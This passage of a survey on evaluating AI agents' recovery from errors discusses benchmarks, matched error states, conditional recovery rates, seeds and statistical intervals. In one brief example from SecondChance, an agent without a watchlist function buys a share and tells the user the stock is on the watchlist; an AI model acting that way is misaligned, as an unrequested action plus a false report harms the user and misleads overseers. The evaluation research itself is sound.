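- Environment and full history: the same state, with all the earlier actions.

Scores were below the clean level with the environment alone, lower with a summary, and lowest with the full history. This pattern is stronger evidence than the headline drop because all three versions start from the same failed runs, so the choice of tasks can't explain why more history led to lower scores. Letta's explanation is that the earlier agent's mistaken actions misled the models.

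More recent results are mixed. In *ContinuityBench*, agents given only a summary did better than agents given a summary and the full action history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption.

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of Letta's result. Six models continued 739 synthetic tasks from histories that GPT-5 had generated. Each model received the full history, only the most recent part of the transcript, or a structured record of facts, commitments and completed actions. All six did best with the full history. GPT-5.4, for example, met every requirement in 44.7% of tasks with the recent transcript, 52.1% with the structured record and 57.9% with the full history.

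The most likely reason for the difference is that the histories in Li and colleagues' tasks were mostly sound, while the history in Recovery-Bench came from a weak agent that had failed. Li and colleagues also selected tasks that depended on earlier information, so a model that saw more of the history had more of what it needed. The models in the newer study are also stronger and may be better at ignoring irrelevant material.

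An evaluator therefore has to decide which situation to imitate. An agent recovering from its own error normally has the full history, including the reasoning that led to the error, so the full version is the natural choice for measuring self-recovery. A company that plans to pass failed jobs to a second agent can choose what to pass on, and testing several versions would help it decide. Running both the environment-only and full versions also helps explain why an agent fails. If it succeeds with the environment alone but fails with the full history, it can evidently do the repair but relies too much on the record.

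### Whose errors to use

Recovery-Bench took all its errors from one weak model. This makes failures easy to collect, but a stronger agent might never make those errors itself, and could find them strange or unusually easy to fix. GUI-RobustEval took its errors from 12 agents, which gives a wider range.

But some of the agents tested, including OpenCUA-7B, OpenCUA-32B and GUI-Owl-7B, also produced some of the errors. This could put them at a disadvantage, because they start from some states in which they have already failed, while Qwen3-VL-Plus does not. Evaluators can check for this by leaving out each agent's own failures and seeing whether the ranking changes.

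Bang and colleagues take the opposite approach and build a separate set of states for each agent from its own successful runs. They choose a point in a run, have a model drive the task off course from there, and test whether the agent can get back to that point. To score the attempt, they replay the remaining actions from the original run. They count the state as restored if those actions complete the task and the screen also matches.

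A big advantage of this scoring method is that the agent doesn't have to finish the task, because the recorded actions do that. After the repair, this would remove the effect that made GPT 5.1 look so much worse without Jedi, though the agent still has to click accurately during the repair. The disadvantage is that only one form of recovery counts. If an agent opened a different window and found a good way round the problem, the recorded clicks would probably land in the wrong places and the attempt would count as a failure. Each agent also starts from its own states, so a difference between two agents may again come from how difficult those states are.

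The method did show something that completion rates would miss, which is that agents could often restore an earlier state when asked but did not attempt it on their own. When they simply carried on from the error state, they rarely restored the earlier one. When Bang and colleagues explicitly told an agent to return to an earlier state, and gave it a picture of that state and some context, the success rate rose more than tenfold.

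### Whether an agent treats the history as its own

A matched-state test usually presents the history to the agent as its own actions, although another model took them. *Self-Correction Bench* found that models tend to correct errors from outside sources more readily than their own. If an agent can tell that the inserted steps are someone else's, it may therefore check them more critically, and the test would overstate how well it recovers from its own errors.

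In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed models transcripts and asked whether the earlier messages were the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly good at telling its own trajectories from those of other models on software-repair tasks from SWE-bench, but close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern.

Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a trajectory as their own if it had succeeded. This is awkward for recovery tests, which use failed trajectories almost by definition, because these models may be especially unlikely to claim them.

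The other cue was formatting. The testing software had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed how often models disowned the messages. Converting a history from one agent's format to another's could easily leave similar marks. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that conversion is a limitation of their benchmark, but point out that each agent gets the same conversion at every depth, so its decline from depth 0 to depth 5 remains valid. That reasoning doesn't extend to comparisons between agents, because some histories may convert better than others.

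However, models seldom mention that their history has been altered unless someone asks. When Wang and colleagues replaced messages in ordinary conversations and simply told the models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the change, and they rarely did. Most agents in a recovery test will therefore probably continue without comment, though the history they didn't write may still affect what they do.

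A control for this is to let the original agent continue from the same state as well. In every comparison, Gonuguntla rebuilt a partial run and continued one copy with a different model and another with the model that had started it. When the handover came early, the new model chose a different first action from the one in the original run in 74–77% of cases, compared with 6–35% for the original model. The original model's rate is the noise that remains when the model stays the same, and the difference between the two rates is the effect of changing it. Gonuguntla also notes that the new model picks up some of the old one's style from the history, which would make agents look more alike than they are.

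The models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks from the start. The experiment therefore shows how much behaviour changes after a handover, but it provides little evidence about recovery.

### How many runs each state needs

Gonuguntla's controls also show that one run per state is not enough, because a second attempt from the same state may go differently. Both models ran at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. Yet when the smaller model continued its own runs, it departed from the original actions in 90–96% of cases, and the larger one did so in about half. The two models' weights were compressed using different methods, which probably explains this difference better than model size does.

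*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of repeats. It tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, on 12 failed states from Recovery-Bench. From each state, each model tried three recovery actions: retrying, verifying the current result and replacing the agent. Each combination ran eight times, for a total of 864 episodes.

Only 47 of the 864 episodes (5.4%) succeeded, but that rate includes 487 episodes in which the model did not follow the required format. All but one of those counted as failures. Another 13 were invalid for technical reasons. The verifier, the program that checks whether the task is complete, examined the remaining 364 episodes and passed 46 (12.6%).

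Neither percentage measures recovery cleanly. The lower one counts formatting failures as failures to repair the error. The higher one excludes those episodes, which would overstate the recovery skill of a model that tends to break the format on the hardest states. Evaluators should publish both, and if more than half of the episodes fail because of formatting, they should fix the test before drawing conclusions about recovery.

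The study mainly examines a measure that makes unreliable results look reliable. Evaluators sometimes check stability by seeing whether the same action comes out best in repeated runs. Xu and colleagues compared sets of runs this way, keeping all the actions that tied for first place. With one attempt per action, Luna's sets agreed 85.4% of the time, although its success rate in separate runs was 1.4%. In every pair of sets that agreed, all three actions had failed in both sets, so they tied at zero.

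Agreement can't distinguish good recovery from bad. Suppose three actions each succeed 90% of the time. With one attempt per action, two sets of runs will agree on the best action or actions 55% of the time. If each action succeeds only 10% of the time, the agreement is also 55%, because swapping every success for a failure leaves the pattern of ties the same. Similarly, Xu and colleagues prove that with two actions, success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners as rates of 20% and 10%, however many runs the evaluator makes. They recommend reporting any agreement figure with the success rate and the share of comparisons in which everything failed.

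They also recommend recording which state each result came from. In a separate set of 48 comparisons, shuffling results between states changed 8–13% of the conclusions, even though each action's total successes and failures stayed the same.

The number of repeats an evaluator needs depends on the question, and finding the best action for a single state takes many. Xu and colleagues tested a statistical rule that selects an action as best only when the evidence is strong. With a true gap of 40 percentage points between actions, the rule identified the best action 97.9% of the time after 128 runs per action. With a gap of 6 points, it almost never did, even after 512 runs per action.

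Comparing two agents over many states is easier, because each state adds evidence. The standard error of the difference between their average success rates is approximately:

standard error = √((V + W/r) / N)

Here N is the number of error states and r is the number of runs per state for each agent. V is the variance across states of the true gap between the agents, and W is the sum of the two agents' run-to-run variances. Adding more states reduces both the V and W parts, while adding more runs per state reduces only the W part.

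To put in some plausible numbers, suppose the gap typically differs from its average by 20 points, so that V is 0.04, and that W is 0.24. The results for different designs would be:

| Error states | Runs per state for each agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 7.6 points |
| 12 | unlimited | 5.8 points |
| 96 | 1 | 5.4 points |
| 304 | 1 | 3.0 points |
| 304 | 3 | 2.0 points |

The first and third designs use the same number of runs, but spreading them over 96 states gives a more precise estimate than even unlimited repeats of 12 states. The last row roughly matches the design of GUI-RobustEval at a single depth. With a standard error of 2 points, chance could easily produce the 0.9-point gap between GPT 5.1 with Jedi and Qwen3-VL-Flash at depth 0, but not the 32-point gap between GPT 5.1 with and without Jedi.

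Two or three runs per state are still worthwhile because they let the evaluator estimate W instead of guessing it, and distinguish a state that an agent always fails from one that it gets right half the time. After that, the evaluator should usually spend any remaining money on collecting more errors, though people have to find root causes and check replays, which may make each new state much more expensive than another run.

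## Counting only tasks the agent can do without the fault

An agent that starts from a shared error may fail because it could not have completed the task even without the error. To account for this, an evaluator can run each task twice, once clean and once with an injected fault. The score then covers only the tasks the agent completed in the clean run.

For the shop's support agent, the evaluator might take 100 customer requests. In the clean runs the database works normally, and in the faulted runs it returns one outdated customer record. Suppose these are the results:

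| | Faulted run succeeds | Faulted run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Clean run fails | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The conditional recovery rate uses only the top row:

conditional recovery rate = successes in both runs / successes in the clean run = 42 / 70 = 60%

The plain success rate under the fault is 45%. It combines the conditional rate with the clean success rate:

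faulted success = (clean success × conditional rate) + (clean failure × success on tasks the clean run failed)

45% = (70% × 60%) + (30% × 10%)

Suppose two agents have clean success rates of 90% and 50%, and both have a conditional rate of 60%. If neither succeeds on tasks it failed in the clean run, they succeed in 54% and 30% of the faulted runs. The conditional rate removes that 24-point gap, but it doesn't show whether the error can be repaired at all, because the clean run never contains the error.

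### When the confirmation gets lost

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) is a benchmark built around this calculation. The main fault it tests is the lost acknowledgment. For example, an agent might ask a payment service to charge a customer $1,200 for a subscription renewal. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation gets back. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the charge had never gone through. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice. A run counts as a success only if the agent reaches the goal with no duplicate or missing effects.

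The main study used 12 test workflows in areas such as payments, databases, messaging and cloud deployment. It ran two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, in two agent frameworks, with three recovery methods:

- Naive retry: software resends a failed call up to three times.
- Idempotency keys: each request carries a label, and a service that supports these labels ignores a repeat.
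- Local journal: software on the agent's side records each call but cannot look up what the service did.

Using 20 random seeds per combination gave 12 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 20 = 2,880 pairs of runs. The clean run succeeded in 2,406 pairs (83.54%). The faulted run succeeded in 1,124 (39.03%), and the clean run also succeeded in all of these, so the conditional recovery rate was 1,124 / 2,406, or 46.72%.

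The number 1,124 appears twice because none of the 474 pairs with a failed clean run succeeded under the fault. In this data set, the conditional rate therefore equals the faulted success rate divided by the clean success rate. In the support agent's example, the same division would give 64% instead of 60%, because three tasks succeeded only with the fault.

The workflows differed sharply, which the average does not show. With naive retry, the conditional rate was 100% in three workflows, 0% in five, and between 0% and 100% in another three. The twelfth workflow, an object swap in cloud storage, never succeeded in a clean run, so its conditional rate is undefined (0/0).

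Whether a repeated request did harm depended largely on the service receiving it. A Git repository rejects a second release tag with the same name, so repeating the request does no harm, but a pager service pages the engineer again. Idempotency keys raised the overall conditional rate from 42.77% to 53.49%, but only three of the 12 workflows used a service that supported them.

### The moment of the fault

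Sah and colleagues also tested two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, with faults at different moments. Across the 12 workflows, naive retry had a conditional rate of 78.44% when the call failed before the service changed anything, and 21.48% when the change went through and only the confirmation was missing.

Four workflows had several steps and could also break down halfway through a change. These are their conditional rates, with a fourth method that checks the state of the service before it resends anything:

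| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Confirmation lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0.00% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0.00% | 45.98% |
| Local journal | 76.68% | 0.00% | 45.57% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

The methods are nearly equal when the fault strikes before the change, because resending is safe, but checking first helps a lot when it strikes afterward. In the middle column, the checking method always recovered one workflow, a cloud deployment, and never recovered the other three. In the Git workflow, for example, the interrupted operation left a lock file, and the method had no step to remove it. An evaluator who reports one conditional rate should therefore also report when the fault struck.

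### Resampling tasks instead of runs

On ten workflows that both Llama models could do, the 8B model had a conditional rate of 44.50% (445 of 1,000) and the 3B model had 54.17% (547 of 1,010). If all 2,010 results were independent, the 95% interval for the 9.67-point gap would be about 5 to 14 points, clearly favoring the 3B model.

But the results are not independent. If a service accepts duplicate charges, it does so with all 20 seeds. Sah and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks:

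1. Draw tasks at random from the set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include every run of each task drawn, as many times as the task appears.
3. Recalculate the rate or the gap.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

With this method, the interval runs from a 27.1-point lead for the 3B model to a 7.7-point lead for the 8B model, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. The model comparison also has only 2,010 clean successes, although the results for individual workflows imply that any ten workflows should have at least 2,166. Some runs may be missing from the comparison, or one of the counts may be wrong.

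The intervals for the newer models are just as wide. With naive retry and a lost confirmation, Gemini recovered in 82 of 389 pairs, or 21.1%. Treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of about 17–25%, while resampling tasks gives 2.7–43.9%. About 15 independent results would give an interval that wide. More seeds would barely narrow it, since they add no new tasks.

Even the 10.7-point advantage of idempotency keys over naive retry has an interval from 0 to 24 points. The advantage remained when Sah and colleagues left out any single workflow, but that doesn't show that twelve different workflows would give the same result. The difference between fault timings is much clearer, at 57 points with an interval from 27 to 85.

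The right interval depends on whether the result needs to generalise to other workflows. A company that runs exactly these 12 can use the narrow one. With so few tasks, even the wide interval is approximate.

### Each agent chooses its own test

Conditioning on clean success has the side effect that each agent's own successes determine which tasks it is scored on. Suppose agent A solves 50 easy and 40 hard tasks in clean runs, and recovers from the fault on 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Agent B solves only the 50 easy tasks and recovers on 70% of them.

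| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks recovered | 40 of 50 (80%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Hard tasks recovered | 12 of 40 (30%) | none solved |
| Conditional recovery rate | 52 of 90 (58%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

B has the higher conditional rate overall, but on the 50 tasks that both agents can do, A's rate is 80% and B's is 70%. A's overall rate is lower only because it also includes the hard tasks that A can do.

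This could matter in *SWE-Residual*, a benchmark in which coding agents inherit someone else's unfinished work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, had other agents attempt programming tasks, and kept the attempts that an agent had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. A new agent then received the original request and the altered code, with no warning that anything was wrong. For three agents, the researchers looked separately at the tasks each had solved from a clean start. These are the results on the 90 tasks from DeepSWE, with their conditional failure rates turned into success rates:

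| Agent | Clean success | Conditional success on its own solved tasks | Success from inherited work on all 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 24.6% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 21.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 36.6% | 30.6% |

Like agent B, Qwen solved the fewest tasks from a clean start and has the highest conditional rate. But the last column covers the same 90 tasks for all three agents, and Qwen still leads by more than 10 points, so the choice of tasks can't fully explain its higher rate.

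The table also shows that conditioning can exclude many successes. Qwen's successes from inherited work total about 27.5 tasks after averaging across the different inherited versions of each task. Only about 17 of these come from tasks it had also solved from a clean start. The conditional rate excludes the rest, nearly two-fifths of the total. Qwen may have been unlucky in some of its clean runs, or the inherited work may have helped it, since the typical inherited version already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

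The simplest remedy is to compare agents only on tasks that all of them solved in clean runs. Sah and colleagues applied a similar filter when comparing early and late faults. When they kept only the 743 cases in which the clean run had succeeded in both experiments, the gap between early and late faults barely changed, from 57.0 to 57.3 points. The drawback of comparing agents this way is that adding one weak agent can remove most of the hard tasks.

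Weighting difficulty classes the same way for every agent keeps more of the data. The evaluator sorts tasks by difficulty, calculates each agent's conditional rate within each class, and averages those rates using the shared weights. Suppose agent B had also solved 10 hard tasks and recovered on 2 of them. Its overall conditional rate would be 62%, still ahead of A's 58%. With equal weight on easy and hard tasks, A would lead 55% to 45%. This method only works for classes in which every agent has solved enough tasks to give a meaningful rate. Difficulty should also be measured independently of the runs being compared, for example by how long the tasks take people.

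### The same problem in medical trials

Medical statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem. Suppose a trial measures patients' quality of life a year after treatment. Patients who have died have no score, and comparing only the survivors in the two groups can mislead, because the treatment may have kept alive some very ill patients who lower the treated group's average. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* gives an example in which treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors 750, even though the treatment raises the score by 200 among patients who would survive either way.

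In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a general solution called principal stratification. It sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment: some would survive either way, some only with the treatment, some only without it, and some in neither case. Researchers then compare treatments within one of these groups. The treatment a patient receives cannot change which group the patient belongs to, so any difference within the group is an effect of the treatment. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) point out that selecting patients by their observed result does not, in general, give a valid causal comparison.

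In agent evaluation, the two agents correspond to the two treatments, solving a task without the fault corresponds to survival, and solving it with the fault corresponds to quality of life. Scoring each agent on the tasks it solves without the fault is like comparing the survivors of each treatment. The tasks that both agents can solve without the fault correspond to the patients who would survive under either treatment.

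A patient can receive only one of the treatments, so nobody knows for certain which patients would have survived on either one. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects to the method because this group is unknown and may be tiny, and because finding its results takes assumptions that no experiment could disprove. Evaluators have a big advantage over doctors because they can run both agents on every task and see which ones both solve. The group may still be small, though, and an agent that solves a task once may not solve it again.

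### When a clean success is partly luck

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each task, and the fault has no effect. If the clean and faulted runs are independent, both succeed in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs. The clean run succeeds in 50% of pairs, so the conditional recovery rate is 25% / 50% = 50%. The agent appears to fail half of its recoveries, even though the fault did not affect any of the runs.

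More generally, let p be the agent's chance of completing a given task. With a harmless fault and independent runs:

conditional rate = (sum of p²) / (sum of p) = average p + (variance of p / average p)

The conditional success rate counts only tasks the agent completed in a clean run. Even when the fault is harmless, this rate reaches 100% only if the agent always completes every task it can ever complete. For example, an agent with a clean success rate of 50% might always complete half the tasks and never complete the others, which gives a conditional rate of 100%. If it instead has a 50% chance of completing each task, the conditional rate is 50%.

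Kraishan measured this variation by comparing fault-free runs with each other. A run counted as recovered if it left the environment in the same final state as a separate fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched in only 63.3% of cases. The match rate was 59.6% after a timeout, 59.2% after a renamed parameter and 60.4% after a silently altered value. Each of these faults therefore lowered the match rate by 3 or 4 points, which is within normal variation, but would seem to lower it by about 40 if the baseline were assumed to be 100%. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

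Differences in consistency between models can also look like differences in recovery skill. Without a fault, two runs of the same task matched 84.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 without its reasoning mode, and 41.7% of the time for DeepSeek-V3. After faults, Haiku recovered in 68.3% of cases and DeepSeek in 42.1%. On these figures, the faults did DeepSeek no measurable harm, and its low recovery score mostly reflects how much its runs vary anyway. However, DeepSeek's baseline is rough because it comes from 48 clean runs of 24 tasks, and a score that starts so low has less room to fall.

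Selecting clean successes also means that the agent can only do worse in the second run. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, show this effect in a related experiment on household tasks in a text-based world. They gave an agent an extra look at its surroundings when its information was already correct. In the 93 tasks the agent had originally completed, the extra look turned six successes into failures, a drop of 6.5 percentage points. It also turned two of the 13 original failures into successes, so the drop across all 106 tasks was 3.8 points.

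#### What identical seeds fix

Sah and colleagues gave both runs in a pair the same random seed, which removes part of the noise. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and a random number decides which one it produces. With the same seed and input, two runs get the same random numbers, so in principle they produce the same text and the faulted run matches the clean run until the fault.

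After the fault, the agent's inputs differ between the two runs. An error message may lead the agent to write an extra sentence, and from then on each random number applies to a different word than it did in the clean run. A lucky guess late in the clean run may not happen again, and the evaluator would count this as a failed recovery even if the fault has nothing to do with that part of the task.

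A shared seed also doesn't make a task easier or harder on average. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, studied shared randomness between different models. Sharing randomness changes which outputs occur together, but not each model's own success rate. It makes comparisons more precise, and in their experiments it cut the number of samples needed to compare two models by up to 75%.

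The conditional recovery rate, however, depends on how often both runs succeed. In the coin-toss example, the rate is 50% with independent runs, and would be 100% if shared randomness always gave both runs the same outcome. The clean and faulted success rates stay at 50% in both cases. With *UndoBench*'s rates of 83.54% and 39.03%, the conditional rate could be from 27.0% to 46.7%. The reported 46.72% is the highest value possible. Evaluators should therefore say whether the paired runs shared a seed, and should not compare a rate from shared seeds with one from independent runs.

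Seeds may not work as intended, because companies that host models don't guarantee identical outputs. In one *UndoBench* experiment with hosted models, the clean run succeeded in 762 pairs, and the faulted run failed in 21 of them. In 17 of those 21, the faulted run ended before the agent had called any tools, because the model's response was empty or invalid. The fault cannot have caused these 17 failures, since it had not happened yet.

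#### How repeated clean runs help

An evaluator can require more than one clean success. Requiring three would screen out most lucky passes, because an agent with a 50% chance of passing one run has only a one-in-eight chance of passing three in a row. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests recovery in desktop work, describes a similar rule for failures, counting a task as a genuine failure only if the agent fails all three of its clean runs.

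Counting only tasks the agent can do without the fault reduces the effect of general capability on the recovery score but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half the tasks and a 50% chance on the rest, and the fault is harmless. If we keep only the tasks it completed in one fault-free run, it will succeed on 79% of them, on average, when the fault is added. Requiring three fault-free successes raises this to 89%, which is still short of 100%, and leaves fewer tasks, most of them easy.

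It is usually better to use the extra run as a baseline. The evaluator uses one clean run to select tasks, then runs the agent twice more on each selected task, once without the fault and once with it. In the example, the agent would succeed in 79% of each set of runs, correctly showing that the fault does not lower its success rate. Both later runs need new seeds, because a clean run with the old seed might repeat the original success. If the evaluator can run each task many times, it is simpler to estimate the clean and faulted success rates for each task and compare them directly.

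### What the gap between the scores shows

The drop from 83.54% to 39.03% does not by itself show that task competence and recovery are distinct dimensions, although Sah and colleagues conclude from it that they are. A student might score 84% on one mathematics exam and 39% on a harder one, even though both test only mathematics.

Suppose agents differ in a single general skill and complete a task whenever their skill exceeds its difficulty. A fault adds to the difficulty. Every agent will then do worse with faults, and its conditional recovery rate will be below 100% if the fault makes some tasks too difficult for it. No agent will succeed under the fault on a task it failed without one, and none did in the 2,880 pairs. The main *UndoBench* result is what a single skill would produce, though it doesn't prove that there is only one.

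Part of the gap may have little to do with the agent's skill. In another experiment with the two newer models, Sah and colleagues made every service recognise and ignore repeated requests. The conditional rate rose from 33.20% to 97.24% with the same models and fault, so most of the shortfall had come from how the services handled repeats. A careful agent could have avoided some of the damage by checking before it tried again, but with these recovery methods the surrounding software partly controlled resending.

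Differences between agents are more informative than the average drop. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered the information that ten models received during office and software tasks, for example by removing part of a request or misdescribing a tool. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean version of one benchmark. With the alterations, Hunyuan scored 54.1 and Qwen 36.4, so the clean score did not predict how far each would drop.

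That is a reason to test robustness directly, but it doesn't show a separate ability. The clean scores come from only 25 tasks, so one model could actually be 10 points better than the other. Even if the models were equal on these easier tasks, they may differ on harder ones. A useful control would be a set of fault-free tasks that are harder for ordinary reasons, such as having more steps. If Hunyuan beat Qwen by as much on those, the difference could be explained without a special skill at handling faults.

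In *SWE-Residual*, Li and colleagues checked individual hidden tests that the inherited code failed. The five agents they tested passed 72.8–88.4% of these tests when starting clean, so they could usually write the missing code. They passed only 14.4–47.7% when starting from the inherited code. The difference was especially clear in files that needed changes but that the previous agent had not edited. Agents edited at least one of these files in 40.5–47.9% of clean runs but only 6.7–15.0% of runs with inherited work, although they often opened and read them.

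In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an encryption feature that failed 11 hidden tests. It reviewed the existing changes, ran the visible tests, which all passed, and submitted the work without editing any files. It had passed all 11 hidden tests when it started without the faulty code, so a lack of programming skill can't explain the failure. It evidently did not check the inherited code against the request closely enough to see what was missing, but ordinary programming requires that kind of checking too.

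## Checking that the error can be repaired and the task finished

Suppose the shop's support agent closes Maria Santos's request with the wrong customer's record still changed and the right one untouched. This counts as a failed recovery, but the agent may not have had a fair chance. If no invoice or backup shows the overwritten address, nobody could restore it. If the agent's tools show nothing that distinguishes the two customers, it could not have seen the mistake. And if it can't use the update function properly, it would have failed even after someone else repaired the wrong customer's record. Counting only tasks that the agent completed in a clean run helps with the last problem but not the other two.

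An evaluator can test each explanation:

| Possible reason for the failure | Check |
|---|---|
| No repair exists | Carry out a repair from the same error state, or prove from the system's code that none is possible |
| The agent had no evidence of the error | Find a permitted action that would reveal the error, and see whether the agent took it |
| The agent did not know what to repair or how | Give it a repair plan |
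| The agent could not have finished anyway | Make the repair for it and let it continue |

### Labelling errors as repairable

*SecondChance* covers all of these except the second. Its errors arose naturally as ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks from three existing benchmarks: τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated telecom or bank customer; BFCL, where it handles a series of scripted requests by calling functions; and AppWorld, where it works across personal apps. A program replayed the 4,568 valid attempts and flagged 1,886 changes that departed from the reference solution. The researchers then chose 129 recorded error states, called checkpoints, using a fixed procedure that ignored how any model later recovered. A new agent starting from a checkpoint inherits exactly one detected error.

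People reviewed only 27 of the 129 errors individually. For the other 102, the only checks were the program and a scan by an AI model, so a few may be acceptable alternatives rather than errors.

Before testing any agent on the checkpoints, the researchers labelled each error:

- Demonstrated fix (57 errors): they ran a sequence of permitted actions from the checkpoint, and it corrected the error.
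- Proven impossible (15 errors): the environment's code shows that no available operation can produce the corrected state.
- Unknown (57 errors): they had neither a working fix nor a proof.

One working sequence of actions is enough to show that an error can be repaired, but showing that it can't be repaired requires ruling out every sequence. In one case, a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. Correcting this error means returning the list of orders and the order counter to their earlier values. The trading system can mark an order as cancelled but can't delete it, and the counter only goes up, so no sequence of actions can restore those values.

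The proof depends on a target that requires exact restoration, but most people would probably accept a cancelled order as a good repair. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, separates reversible actions, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, from "compensatable" ones, whose lasting effects a later action can offset. Its example of compensation is sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. The stock order seems compensatable too, so with a looser target, fewer than 15 errors might be impossible to correct.

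It also matters when an error becomes impossible to correct. In nine of the 30 BFCL trajectories that were checked state by state, the erroneous action itself made correction impossible, so only prevention would have helped. In 14, the agent could still have corrected the error at the end of the trajectory. The other seven were unclear.

Labeling each tool as reversible or not would take less work, but it is less reliable. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. A reviewer working with AI assistance approved ratings for 148 of them, and only 75 of those matched the original ratings. In experiments with files, databases and browsers, whether an action could be undone depended on what earlier state the system had saved, what had changed since and which recovery route the agent took. The same "overwrite" function may be reversible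 in a folder with automatic backups but permanent in one without them.

The labels in *SecondChance* agreed well with the results of agent tests. None of 720 runs corrected an error that had been proved impossible to correct. But agents corrected four of the 57 errors labeled "unknown", so an evaluator should not treat "unknown" as "impossible".

The recovery rate also depends on which errors are counted. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 20 of the 75 checkpoints it attempted, or 27%. All 20 were among the 37 checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, where its rate was 54%. The true rate for repairable errors is probably between the two, because the 27% figure includes errors that nobody can fix, while the 54% figure leaves out errors for which the researchers found no fix, which are likely to be harder. The researchers describe the errors with a demonstrated fix as simpler, typically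 involving a single field or effect.

Even among these 57 errors, there were 12 that no model corrected, with or without help. A demonstrated fix shows that a correction exists, but the agent may not have the information it needs to find it.

### Testing what a failed run could still achieve

An evaluator with a reference solution can use it to test whether a failed run was still salvageable. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) did this for 596 failed runs by Llama-3.1-8B in simulated airline and retail customer service. They cut each run off after every step, applied the remaining known-good database changes, and checked whether the database reached its target state.

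In 530 of the 596 failures (89%), the target remained reachable throughout, and the agent had typically stopped early or passed the customer to a human. In the other 66, the known-good changes could no longer reach the target after some step.

A run that passes this test was salvageable, but a run that fails it may have been salvageable too. In the shop example, the known-good change is to write the new address to the correct Maria Santos's record. That leaves the other customer's record wrong, so the test would mark the target as unreachable even if the agent could restore that customer's address from an old invoice. Since 66 runs failed the test, at most 66 were beyond repair.

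The share of failures in which the target went out of reach varied a lot:

| Tasks | Agent | Failures tested | Target went out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| Airline service | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| Retail service, τ²-bench | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| Telecom service, τ²-bench | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| Software repair | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |

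The software figure is 7.6% if "out of reach" means that the code fails its tests after the reference repair, but 52.4% if it means that the reference patch no longer applies. Naagarajan and Streif also ran full-length trajectories through their procedure to check whether it reproduced each benchmark's own scores. It did so for only 80 of 100 airline runs in τ²-bench, so they left those results out.

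The salvageable share can be high even when few runs contain errors to recover from, because a run in which the agent gives up without making any wrong changes also counts as salvageable. Scoring recovery on the 530 salvageable runs would largely measure whether an agent keeps going and can do the remaining work.

### Guaranteeing another route

Evaluators can also design tasks so that when one route to the answer fails, another remains. In *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), agents answer 830 questions by calling functions that query databases. Each question has at least two routes to the answer that share no functions. For example, one function might run the whole query, while a chain of smaller functions runs it in parts. When the agent tries one route, the environment disables it and tells the agent to try a different function, while the other route still works.

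GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% without these failures to 38.4% with them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 71.4% to 41.1%. Both models are now old, but the reasons for their wrong answers are still instructive. Agents had to search a library of 4,450 functions, and in 53–66% of the wrong answers, their searches never returned the right function. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions involved in each question, disabling a function lowered its accuracy only slightly. Much of the drop in the full benchmark therefore seems to come from the difficulty of searching.

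Even if a second route exists, the agent may not be able to find it. To check this, an evaluator could disable the first route before the run begins and never mention it to the agent. If the agent fails, the second route is too hard for it even without an interruption.

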